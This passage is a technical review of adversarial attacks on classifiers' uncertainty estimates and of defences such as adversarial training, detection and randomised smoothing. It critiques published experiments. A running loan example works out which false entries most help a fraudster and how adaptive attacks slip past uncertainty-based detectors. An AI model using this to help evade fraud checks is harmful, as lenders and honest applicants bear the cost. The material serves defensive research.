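In *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, a white-box attacker trains a separate network to choose which parts of an image to change. This network, the mask model, outputs a probability for each colour value in the image, and the attacker uses the probabilities to draw a mask $\omega$ of ones and zeros. An ordinary attack then changes the image only where the mask is one. The mask model learns to maximise

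$$U(\omega \odot x) + \max_{x'} L_{\text{adv}}(x', y) - \lambda\,\lVert \omega \rVert_1$$

Here $U(\omega \odot x)$ is the classifier's epistemic uncertainty about the image with every unselected value set to zero. $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how thoroughly the best attack within the mask fools the classifier, and the term with $\lambda$ penalises large masks. Most classifiers don't estimate their own epistemic uncertainty. For these, the attacker trains another small network that adds random noise to the classifier's last hidden layer and measures how much the predictions vary.

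The quantity $U(\omega \odot x)$ measures uncertainty about a picture that contains only the selected pixels, so it is not an uncertainty attribution for the whole image. In a photograph of an aeroplane, a patch of blue sky could have a high $U$ because the sky alone doesn't show what the object is, but the patch might contribute nothing to the classifier's uncertainty about the full photograph.

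The experiments used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs. The main attack ran 100 steps of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. These are the accuracies that remained on CIFAR-10, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Classifier | No attack | Whole image | Learned mask | Random mask | Values changed, learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55% |
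| Trained on PGD-style attacks | 84.8% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 61.5% | 56% |
| Trained on spatial distortions | 82.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 87% |
| Bayesian, undefended | 89.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% |
| Bayesian, adversarially trained | 78.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 29.3% | 63% |

The learned masks did almost as much damage as attacks on the whole image, and much more than random masks in most rows. A second attack, which shifts colours instead of adding noise, gave a similar result. It left the undefended network with 64% accuracy when it could change the whole image, 66% when limited to learned masks and 83% when limited to random ones.

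The paper doesn't give the size of the random masks, so the learned masks may have done better partly because they changed more of the image. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that uncertain regions are the best ones to attack. This matters most for the network trained on spatial distortions, where the learned masks changed 87% of the values, almost as many as the attack on the whole image, which changed 89%.

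The other gap is that the mask model learned from the attack's success as well as from the uncertainty. A mask trained on $L_{\text{adv}}$ alone would probably also beat a random one. Isolating the effect of uncertainty would require retraining the mask model without $U$ in the objective. The experiment also needs a comparison with a mask of equal size made from the largest gradients, since a white-box attacker could build one without training anything. The paper reports neither test.

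The masks are also too large to show much about sparse attacks. Changing 55% of a CIFAR-10 image alters about 1,700 of its 3,072 colour values, while the sparse attacks described earlier have limits such as 120 pixels. For two networks on STL-10, the learned masks changed only 27% to 28% of the values and still reduced accuracy to zero, but there was no random mask for comparison.

The paper also claims that the altered images look more like the originals. It reports average scores over 100 images on LPIPS, which compares how a separate image network responds to two pictures and is zero when there is no difference. For the undefended STL-10 network, the learned mask reduced the average from 0.0079 to 0.0041. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD-style attacks, the average fell only from 0.0092 to 0.0091. Changing fewer values within the same limit tends to keep an image closer to the original,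 however those values are chosen. The improvement on STL-10 may therefore come entirely from making fewer changes rather than from using uncertainty.

### Following the slope of the uncertainty

Tuna and colleagues use uncertainty to choose a direction of change. Their attack alters every pixel, so it doesn't select features. The attacker runs the network 50 times with Monte Carlo dropout, calculates the variance of each class's probability across the runs, and averages the variances over the classes to get the uncertainty $U$. The attack then replaces the loss in FGSM with $U$.

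Unlike the loss, $U$ doesn't depend on the true label, so the attacker doesn't need to know the right answer. Tuna and colleagues also repeated the step, as in BIM, and tested a combined attack that follows both slopes. These are the shares of correctly classified images that each attack changed to a wrong class:

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Images of clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, loss | 47.34% | 59.40% | 70.83% |
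| One step, uncertainty | 47.80% | 62.73% | 69.76% |
| Repeated, loss | 82.59% | 82.86% | 88.06% |
| Repeated, uncertainty | 75.68% | 84.71% | 85.57% |
| Repeated, both | 85.40% | 89.92% | 90.03% |

Uncertainty alone was about as good as the loss for a single step. When repeated, it was worse on two of the three datasets. The combined attack did best on all three, beating the loss by 2.8, 7.1 and 2.0 percentage points.

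Much of that gain could come from longer steps. In each round, the combined attack adds a full step along the slope of the uncertainty to a full step along the slope of the loss, so a pixel moves twice as far where the slopes point the same way and stays still where they point in opposite directions. On digits and clothing, one step was a fifth of the maximum change allowed per pixel, so a pixel needed five rounds to reach its limit with the loss alone but only three with both. Tuna and colleagues point to a digit that the combined attack changed in two rounds and the other attacks changed in four, but doubling the step size could produce that difference without using uncertainty.

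The loss attack was also weak. It had only ten rounds on digits and clothing and five on CIFAR-10, with no random restarts. Each round of the combined attack needed 50 extra runs of the network, so the same computation would have allowed hundreds of rounds of the loss attack. A fair test would match both the step length and the computation. Tuna and colleagues say they wanted to show that uncertainty can be exploited, not to build the strongest attack, and their results support that more modest claim.

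They also compared the loss gradient and the uncertainty gradient on two images. On one digit, the signs of the gradients agreed for 693 of the 784 pixels, or 88%. The highest loss they found was 3.783 in the direction of the loss gradient and 3.713 in the direction of the uncertainty gradient. On another digit, the signs agreed for 639 pixels, or 82%. The uncertainty direction reached a loss of 0.811, compared with 0.285 for the loss direction, and only the uncertainty direction changed the prediction. Uncertainty can therefore help when the loss gradient is a poor guide, but two images don't show how often this happens or whether a few random restarts would help just as much.

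### Why the slopes agree, and where they part

A short calculation for two classes shows why the two attacks take such similar steps. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct class, and suppose that dropout makes the network's raw score, or logit, vary with standard deviation $s$. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, so for small $s$ the variance of the probability is approximately

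$$s^2\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The variance is $0.0081\,s^2$ when $p$ is 0.9, rises to $0.0625\,s^2$ when $p$ is 0.5, and falls back to $0.0081\,s^2$ when $p$ is 0.1. If $s$ were the same for every input, an attacker starting from a correct prediction could raise the variance only by lowering $p$, which also raises the loss. Both attacks would take the same steps until they reached the decision boundary. Uncertainty therefore adds information only to the extent that $s$ varies across inputs.

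Beyond the boundary, the loss continues to rise as the prediction becomes more confidently wrong, but the variance starts to fall, so an attacker maximising uncertainty turns back towards it. Manunza (2021), in *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation*, found this effect with attacks that maximise entropy. The target was a network trained on ordinary handwritten digits, and each pixel could change by up to 0.3. PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts reduced accuracy to zero, while the entropy attack with the same number of steps and restarts left it at 34.5%. Even FGSM, which takes only one step, reduced it to 6.4%.

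Manunza also ran both attacks on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 steps with no limit on the size of the change. PGD made the pictures almost unrecognisable, while the entropy attack left their content visible, as would be expected if the attack settled near the boundary. Manunza questions whether the entropy attack counts as an attack and uses it mainly for adversarial training.

The attack by Tuna and colleagues avoids part of this problem by stopping as soon as the prediction changes. Another version continued after the change, reducing the variance to make the wrong prediction more certain. Its success rate on digits was 65.13%, compared with 75.68% for the version that stopped. Tuna and colleagues explain that the variance can peak some way past the boundary. If an image has crossed the boundary but not the peak, reducing the variance moves it back to its original class.

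Models that predict a number, such as a credit score, have no decision boundary, and the gradients of their prediction and uncertainty can point in unrelated directions. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, illustrate this with Bayesian linear regression on two features. Attacks on the predicted value moved every input in the same direction, set by the average coefficients. For the attacks on uncertainty, they reduced the training set to ten points, because more data would have left little epistemic uncertainty to increase. Most attacks that raised the variance moved inputs away from the training data.

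The loan model shows how this could mislead a fraudster. Suppose the lender predicts a repayment score of $-2$ times debt plus 0.5 times months in the job, with both entries standardised so that the average customer has zero. The lender knows the debt coefficient well, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the coefficient for months has a standard deviation of 0.8. If the errors in the two are independent, the epistemic variance is $0.01 \times \text{debt}^2 + 0.64 \times \text{months}^2$. An applicant with a debt of 1 and a job entry of $-1$ has these options:

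| Change to the application | Predicted score | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | 0.65 |
| Lower months by 1 | −3.0 | 2.57 |
| Raise months by 1 | −2.0 | 0.01 |
| Lower debt by 1 | −0.5 | 0.64 |

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from months in the job, so an accurate chart of its sources would mark that entry. To increase the uncertainty, the applicant would have to claim even less time in the job, which would worsen the score. Claiming more time improves the score a little and makes the model more certain, because it moves the applicant towards the average customer. The most effective lie is about debt, which contributes almost nothing to the uncertainty.

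### Attacks on the uncertainty estimate itself

Some attackers aim to change a model's confidence rather than its predictions. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a loan company that lends only when its model predicts repayment with high confidence. A rival could drive the company towards bankruptcy by raising the model's confidence when it wrongly predicts that an applicant will repay. The model's accuracy would not change, so checking it would not reveal the attack.

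Their attack lowers the confidence of correct predictions and raises the confidence of wrong ones. It has three steps:

1. Compute the slope of the confidence score with respect to each input value.
2. Move every value by $\epsilon$, against the slope if the prediction is correct and along it if the prediction is wrong.
3. If the predicted class has changed, halve $\epsilon$ and try again, up to 15 times.

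The attacker needs to know whether each prediction is correct, which may be difficult in practice. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest using another accurate model to check this. The loan company's rival could skip the check and raise the confidence of every approval.

The measure of damage was the error rate among the predictions a user would keep after discarding the least confident ones, averaged over every possible cut-off. For EfficientNetB0, an image classifier with 77.67% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, the average was 0.069. A white-box attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.005, about 1.3 of the 255 brightness levels, raised it to 0.553 without changing accuracy. This was close to the maximum of 0.558, which would occur if every wrong prediction ranked above every correct one in confidence. Almost all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong under the attack.

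An attacker without the model's parameters could also do harm. The attack calculated the slopes with ten other networks, used only the target's predicted classes, and raised the average to 0.185 with the same limit.

When the system measured uncertainty by the variance across ten dropout runs, the obvious attack was to follow the slope of that variance. Galil and El-Yaniv compared this with an attack on the softmax score, the probability that the network gives to its predicted class in one ordinary run. They judged both by the damage to the ranking based on variance. With a limit of 0.005, these were the average error rates:

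| Network | No attack | Attack on the variance | Attack on the softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| VGG16 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Attacking the softmax score was therefore more effective against the uncertainty estimate than attacking the estimate directly. When the system used entropy instead of variance, attacking the entropy directly worked slightly better with a limit of 0.00005, but attacking the softmax score worked better with larger limits. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the softmax score gives more direct control over the distance to the decision boundary. Another possible reason is that a slope estimated from ten random runs is noisy.

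Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, reached a similar result with a different goal. Their attacker wants low uncertainty on every input, for example so that a doctor trusts a poor tumour outline. One attack minimised the variance of the predictions directly. The other, called the stabilising attack, pushed the average prediction further towards the class already most likely. In networks with dropout on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the stabilising attack reduced both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty more than the direct attack did. This fits the two-class formula, in which the variance approaches zero as $p$ approaches 1, even if $s$ doesn't change.

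They also tested a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. Its uncertainty was high along the edges of objects, where the correct class changes abruptly. Minimising the variance reduced the uncertainty elsewhere but had less effect at the edges. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, removed the uncertainty at the edges too. This single target class for the whole image worked better, so the attack did not need to concentrate on the uncertain pixels.

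The two studies' findings about deep ensembles seem to conflict, but they can both be true, since the studies compared ensembles with different alternatives and measured different kinds of damage. Ledda and colleagues found ensembles the easiest to make falsely confident. The variance fell to about $10^{-6}$ in an ensemble of five networks, compared with about $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted attack better than single networks. With a limit of 0.0005, the average error rate rose from 0.063 to 0.134 for an ensemble of ten and from 0.070 to 0.269 for one network of the same type. With a limit of 0.005, the ensemble's advantage almost disappeared, with averages of 0.511 for the ensemble and 0.555 for the single network.

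An attacker may find it easier to raise uncertainty than to lower it. Arce and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network on handwritten digits and also tested it on letters, for which its uncertainty should be high. Perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5 made the network so uncertain about digits that entropy was nearly useless for separating them from letters. Making the network confident about letters was harder, but perturbations of the same size still removed most of the difference between the two groups.

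In another experiment, Arce and colleagues limited which features the attacker knew. They attacked a Bayesian network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. One attacker knew only the seven most predictive measurements and another only the seven least predictive, so the two had three measurements in common. Both tried to move the wine's expected market value to 3. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, the first attacker missed by 0.43 and the second by 1.36.

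The ranking also mattered when the attackers tried to double both the predicted quality and its standard deviation. The attacker with the seven most predictive features did about as well as one with full knowledge, while the attacker with the other set did much worse. The ranking measured how well each feature predicts quality, not how much it contributes to uncertainty, so the experiment is evidence that a chart of predictive features helps a limited-knowledge attacker even when the attack partly targets uncertainty. A comparison with seven random features would have shown how much of the benefit came from the ranking.

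### Whether attacked inputs look uncertain

If attacks usually made a model less certain, the lender could send every uncertain application to an analyst. Ledda and colleagues describe an early detector based on this idea, which used the variance across dropout runs to catch 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 while falsely flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then designed an adaptive attack that changed the prediction while keeping the variance low. It evaded the detector 98% of the time but needed noticeably larger changes to the images.

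An attack can also end with low uncertainty even if it isn't designed to reduce it. Ledda and colleagues found that during an attack meant to cause errors, uncertainty rose until the prediction changed, then fell as the input moved further into the wrong class. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary therefore leaves an input that looks suspicious, but continuing until the budget is used up can make the input look normal.

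This pattern helps explain why Feng and colleagues found Bayesian networks more certain about many attacked digits than about clean ones. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in CLIP, a much larger model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. They attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with PGD, AutoAttack and a method by Carlini and Wagner, changing each colour value by at most 1/255. On most datasets, accuracy and entropy fell together, so CLIP became more confident as it made more mistakes. With a limit of 2/255, PGD reduced accuracy from an average of 64% on clean images to less than 1% on every dataset.

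A lender with a model like this would catch few false applications by checking the uncertain ones. If the system also returned its uncertainty with each prediction, a fraudster able to submit several drafts could choose one that looked normal.

Detection can still work if it uses something other than the entropy of a single prediction. In *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the defender collects a batch of recent inputs and compares it with a set of clean ones using two measures. The first is how widely the values in the network's last hidden layer spread across each set. The second is how those values respond when the defender adds random noise to every input. The defender combines the two measures and checks the result against random reshufflings of the inputs, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5% per batch.

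On CIFAR-10, this method detected every batch of ten images that PGD had attacked with a limit of 4/255. An earlier method, which mainly compares the averages of the two sets, detected 29%. Zhou and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that both fooled the classifier and reduced the combined measure. The detection rate fell to 82% for batches of ten but was almost 100% for batches of 20. The measure of spread alone detected only 19% of batches of ten when the attack targeted it.

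These results are consistent with the findings on CLIP, because a set of attacked images can have an unusual spread in the hidden layer even if the model is confident about each one. Another weakness of the method is that it detects any change in the quantities it measures, so a lender might get an alarm when a factory closure brings in a different group of honest applicants.

The test also needs attacked inputs to make up a good share of the batch. When only 10 of 50 images were adversarial, the combined test detected 35% of batches, while the measure of spread alone detected 78%. As the share shrinks further, the detection rate approaches the false-alarm rate. This kind of test would therefore be unlikely to catch a fraudster who sends one false application among 49 honest ones.

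## Data augmentation and retraining on the marked variables

A lender who cannot reliably spot a false application can still change the model so that the lie has less effect. Deng and colleagues suggested that developers use the team's scores to find the variables an attacker might target, then augment the training data. In the loan example, that could mean collecting more records of people who have just changed jobs, adding random noise to the job entry in existing records, or training on applications with a deliberately falsified job entry. These remedies fix different problems, and only some of them make a lie less effective.

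### What each remedy can repair

New data reduce epistemic uncertainty. In the linear loan model from the previous section, the coefficient for months in the job was 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Training on four times as many customers of the same kinds would roughly halve the standard deviation and cut the entry's contribution to the variance by three quarters. But if the estimate stays at 0.5, a fraudster still gains 0.5 points by adding one unit to the entry, and still gains 2 by taking one unit off the debt entry. Every attack would work as well as before, even though the chart would show much less uncertainty.

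The model also learns nothing about applicants who lie from records of honest customers. It learns how people who have really spent two years in a job repay, and gives the same score to a fraudster who claims two years. Records of exposed frauds that pair the false entries with the true outcome would be more useful. Neither kind of record can reduce aleatoric uncertainty unless the lender also starts to measure something new about each applicant.

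Random noise changes the slope itself. Suppose the lender fits a linear regression and adds noise with variance $\tau^2$ to feature $j$ each time it uses a record. The average squared error becomes

$$(y - w \cdot x)^2 + \tau^2 w_j^2$$

The extra term penalises a large coefficient. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the coefficient shrinks from $w_j$ to $w_j/(1+\tau^2)$, so noise with a variance of 1 halves the gain from lying about months in the job, from 0.5 to 0.25. The model also becomes less accurate, because an honest applicant's months count half as much.

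Adversarial training replaces random changes with the most harmful ones the developer can find. It looks for the parameters that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that training allows. To aim the training at marked variables, the developer lets only those variables move. Training then pushes down the slopes of those variables and puts no direct pressure on the rest.

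Random noise imitates an attack poorly when it covers many features, because the changes mostly cancel. With 100 features of equal slope, noise moves the output about ten times as far as noise on one feature, whereas an attacker can move it 100 times as far. Noise on a single feature imitates an attack better, because no changes cancel and half of them go in the harmful direction.

### Retraining guided by uncertainty scores

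Bley and colleagues came closest to trying the proposal with new data. They copied the portrait classifiers they had trained without hats or without glasses, and trained the copies further on the omitted pictures. Accuracy on the test portraits rose from 98% to 98.3% for hats and from 97.9% to 98.2% for glasses. Among the test pictures showing the item left out of the original training, they picked the 100 whose uncertainty had fallen most. Most of the fall came from the pixels of the hat or the glasses.

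This is decent evidence that the scores can point to a gap in the data and that filling the gap removes the uncertainty there. Picking the pictures with the largest falls in uncertainty guarantees large falls, but not that they will be in the hat. But Bley and colleagues knew beforehand which pictures to add, and they did not compare the result with adding the same number of other portraits. They also measured accuracy and uncertainty on ordinary pictures, and did not test whether an attacker could still fool the network by altering a few pixels of a hat.

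Wang and colleagues used uncertainty maps to change how a network trains on the data it already has. They rescaled each map $M$ so that its values add up to one, computed the weights

$$A = (1 - M) \odot M$$

and multiplied the network's last set of image features by $1 + \alpha A$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The stated aim was to filter out misleading regions without boosting the background. But $(1-M)M$ rises with $M$ until $M$ reaches 0.5, and at most one pixel can exceed 0.5 if all of them add up to one. Almost everywhere, then, the retrained network gives more weight to the regions that made the old one unsure.

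They trained on small samples, from 500 handwritten digits to 4,000 CIFAR-100 photographs. Average accuracy over four datasets rose from 48.77% to 51.42%, a gain of 2.65 percentage points, or about 5% in relative terms, not the 6% stated in the text. Nearly all of the gain came from CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. Average accuracy was 49.71% with maps made from the plain gradient of the uncertainty and 50.65% with maps from integrated gradients, so less precise maps also helped, and a random map might have helped a little. The test images were ordinary, not adversarial, and a network that relies more on regions where it is uncertain could even be easier to attack there.

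### Retraining against an importance-guided attack

Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance Guided Attack*, an earlier version of the paper on FIGA, did test retraining against an attack. With $n = 8$ features to change and the total change, $\epsilon$, set to 0.05, FIGA cut the average F1 score of eight phishing detectors from 0.94 to 0.47. (F1 combines the share of phishing pages that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right.)

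To harden the detectors, the researchers made attacked copies of the phishing pages in the training data, labelled them as phishing and added them to the originals. In one version of the training data, the attack changed either five features by a large amount or 20 features with an $\epsilon$ of 0.01. The retrained detectors did well against both settings, but their performance dropped sharply when the attack changed four features with an $\epsilon$ of 0.01.

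The attack that got through changed four features, all of which the training had covered, because FIGA always starts from the top of the same ranking. Only the size of the change was new. The ratio $\epsilon/n$, which sets how far each feature moves, was 0.0025 in this attack, 0.0005 in one training setting, and 0.1 or 0.01 in the other (the paper gives $\epsilon$ for that setting as both 0.5 and 0.05). The detectors seem to have learned to recognise two particular sizes of change and missed one in between.

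Gressel and colleagues also drew a random $\epsilon$ between 0.001 and 1 and a random $n$ between 1 and 52 for each training page, but the same attack still succeeded. If the draws were uniform, fewer than 1% of the pages had an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 or less, so the detectors trained on few changes that small. A training attack that searches for the changes that most degrade the current model's performance is more likely to find such gaps than one that follows a fixed procedure.

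Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, combined that kind of search with importance scores. They ran PGD during training under the limit $\lVert \Omega\delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon$, where $\Omega$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries are proportional to $1/|s_i|$ and $s_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$, so a feature with twice the SHAP value may move twice as far. They compared this with ordinary adversarial training, which treats all features alike, keeping the average size of the changes about equal. They tested both methods on malware detection, credit risk and spam, using attacks from other researchers. For Windows malware, the attacks added bytes to real files without breaking them.

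Training weighted by SHAP values resisted the attacks better than uniform training in every application, which is the best evidence that importance scores can help a defender. But other uneven limits also beat uniform training, and on Windows malware the most successful usually used the correlations between features in harmless files instead of importance scores. As a benchmark for the best possible result, Erdemir and colleagues used a mask that let training change only the three groups of features that the attacks could alter. Knowing what an attacker can change may therefore help a defender more than knowing what the model relies on.

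The allowed changes should also be consistent with each other, so changing the debt on a loan form should also change the debt-to-income ratio. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023) changes the raw entries and carries the change through to the features computed from them. Recomputing some of these features in every round takes a lot of computation, so a separate model estimates how they would change. Training then alternates between searching for attacks and updating the classifier until its performance on attacked validation data levels off.

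### When the attack moves elsewhere

Protecting one feature can make a model more vulnerable to changes in another. Suppose a loan form asks for both monthly and annual income, and the model gives each standardised figure a weight of 0.5. The lender's chart marks the monthly figure, so the lender adds noise to it and retrains the model. The noise penalises only the monthly weight, and the model can fit the data with any two weights that add up to 1. Retraining therefore gives the monthly figure a weight of 0 and the annual figure a weight of 1, which doubles the effect of changing the annual figure alone.

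Honest applicants get the same scores as before. A fraudster who can falsify only one entry by one unit used to gain 0.5 and now gains 1 by lying about the annual figure. If the fraudster can falsify both entries, the gain is 1 before and after. If the lender tested the new model by attacking the monthly figure again, the defence would appear to have worked perfectly.

To measure such a shift, an experimenter would let a sparse attack choose its own features before and after retraining, with the same budget, and compare its choices and success rates. The retraining experiments on portraits, phishing pages and malware don't do this. FIGA used one ranking, and the attacks on Windows malware altered the same three groups of features regardless of what the training had covered. Weighting by SHAP values also makes the smallest changes to the least important features during training, and Ballet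 and colleagues recommend attacking those features to avoid notice. It is therefore unknown how much of the benefit would remain if an attacker looked for weaknesses left by retraining.

The same problem arises with adversarial patches, which are small squares of an image that an attacker may fill with any pattern. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020) argues that training with a patch in one fixed place is likely to generalise poorly to patches elsewhere. Random placement should help, but it would rarely put the patch in the most damaging spot. The paper therefore also moves the patch towards more harmful locations during training, and reports no increase in errors on ordinary images. A lender could similarly choose which entries to falsify anew in every training round, instead of fixing the list once from a chart.

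Another option is to make the feature ranking unstable. Gressel and colleagues describe a defence by Lee and colleagues that adds noise to copies of the training data to reorder the most important features, then trains a group of models on the copies. An attacker with one ranking would have the wrong ranking for some of the models. Gressel and colleagues left testing this defence against FIGA to future work.

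### Training on attacks across all features

The simplest way to leave no feature unprotected is to let the training attack change all of them. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* asks whether this also protects a model's uncertainty estimates, and its theory shows why low uncertainty is a bad sign of robustness. Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of one of them is $z$, and an attacker can shift the model's probability by $\beta$. With unlimited data, ordinary training leads to a prediction of $z$, and adversarial training to

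$$z - \beta(2z - 1)$$

If $z$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the adversarially trained model predicts 0.82, and its entropy is 0.68 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for the model without the defence. Choosing the model with less uncertainty would therefore mean choosing the undefended one.

The experiments covered 23 adversarially trained image classifiers. For each image, 150 steps of PGD searched for the highest and lowest entropy within the perturbation budget, and the gap between them measured how far an attacker could manipulate the uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, excluding one network with unreliable gradients, the average gap ranged from 0.335 to 0.920. The network with the smallest gap classified 52% of images correctly under ordinary attacks, while the one with the largest gap classified 64% correctly. Robustness to misclassification and robustness to uncertainty manipulation are therefore partly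 separate, although the paper finds a slight correlation between them.

The paper concludes that adversarial training protects uncertainty without a special defence. Adversarial training does seem to help, but all 23 networks in the study had it, so the comparison with undefended networks relies on earlier work. The protection is also incomplete. In one test, the attacker lowered the networks' uncertainty about images from classes that weren't in their training data. Before the attack, entropy separated these images from those in the training classes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 to 0.84. Under attack, this fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five networks and to 0.35, worse than guessing, for a sixth. The study measured only the entropy of single networks, so it doesn't cover the epistemic uncertainty in the lender's second chart.

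Bayesian networks do have an epistemic part. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, trained such networks against a random attacker. Instead of preparing for a single worst attack, the training averages over a distribution of attacks, for instance a mixture of several types with varying settings. They tested the networks with 50 steps of PGD on the loss and with a version that maximises entropy, both with an $\ell_2$ limit of 2. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits and the typical error (root mean square) in predicting wine quality:

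| Training | Digits, no attack | Digits, loss attack | Digits, entropy attack | Wine, no attack | Wine, loss attack | Wine, entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96% | 6% | 89% | 0.75 | 15.19 | 15.63 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% | 0.76 | 6.46 | 6.70 |
| Mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% | 94% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.12 |

Even the undefended network withstood the entropy attack fairly well on the digits, so a defence tested only against that attack would appear to work even if it did nothing. The two attacks did equal damage on the wines, where there is no decision boundary to turn back towards.

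The mixture's lead over standard adversarial training is probably exaggerated. The standard model was trained on one-step attacks, yet it classified only 44% of digits correctly under a one-step attack. Adding random noise to the same kind of training attack raised that figure to 81%, and accuracy under the 50-step attack to 67%. An effect this large suggests that the standard model was poorly tuned. The mixture also included PGD, so its training already covered the loss attack.

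None of this training needs an importance or uncertainty chart, but a lender could still use the charts to decide which records to collect. The order of adversarial training and retraining on new records may matter. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) reviewed how defences interact and found that a later one can override an earlier one. For instance, adversarial training can erase a watermark that the owner planted through the training data. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning the model on clean new records after adversarial training might undo some of that training's effect. It would be safer to collect the records first and then run adversarial training on the fuller dataset.

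## Randomised smoothing applied to chosen variables

Retraining can make known attacks on the lender's model fail, but it doesn't guarantee that untried attacks will fail too. Randomised smoothing, the other remedy that Deng and colleagues recommend, comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the decision. The proof makes no assumption about what the attacker knows, so within that limit neither the lender's two charts nor the model's gradients help a fraudster.

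To apply smoothing to specific variables, the lender would add more noise to some entries than to others. The proof still holds, but the limit on the changes it covers then differs from entry to entry.

### The procedure and the theorem

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$, called the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. To classify an input $x$, they add random noise $\varepsilon$ to every feature many times and return the class that $f$ gives most often:

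$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is normally distributed, with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for each feature. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ returns the most common class for a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The theorem guarantees that $g$ gives the same answer for every input within an $\ell_2$ distance $R$ of $x$, where

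$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about $-1.28$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst base classifier that fits the known probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and 90% of the noisy copies of $x$ are in class A. An attacker who shifts $x$ by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of copies by $\delta$. This does most harm if $f$ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, with all of class B on the far side. For 90% of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be $1.28\sigma$ from its centre. After any shorter shift, the centre is still on the near side, so more than half of the copies remain in class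 A. With more than two classes, by the same argument, class A keeps a share of at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$, and no other class can exceed $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$. Setting these two bounds equal gives the formula for $R$.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that $R$ is the largest radius that can be certified from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone, because the worst-case classifier changes its prediction just beyond $R$.

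These probabilities can't be calculated exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling. The experiments used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p_A$, then set $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$. If the lower bound was not above one half, the procedure abstained. The chance of a false certificate was at most 0.1% per input, which could still mean about ten false certificates for a lender with 10,000 applications. Sampling also caps the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only about 0.99993, which limits $R$ to about $3.8\sigma$.

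### A different noise level for each feature

If feature $i$ has its own noise level $\sigma_i$, dividing each feature by its noise level gives a rescaled problem in which all the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The original theorem applies there, and scaling back turns the certified ball into an ellipsoid. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, prove that the prediction stays the same for every change $\delta$ that satisfies

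$$\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

With $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 1.28. If feature 1 has noise of 0.5 and feature 2 has noise of 0.1, the certificate covers a change of up to 0.64 in feature 1 alone or 0.13 in feature 2 alone. Changes to both features count towards the same limit, so if feature 1 changes by 0.4, the certificate covers a change of only up to 0.1 in feature 2.

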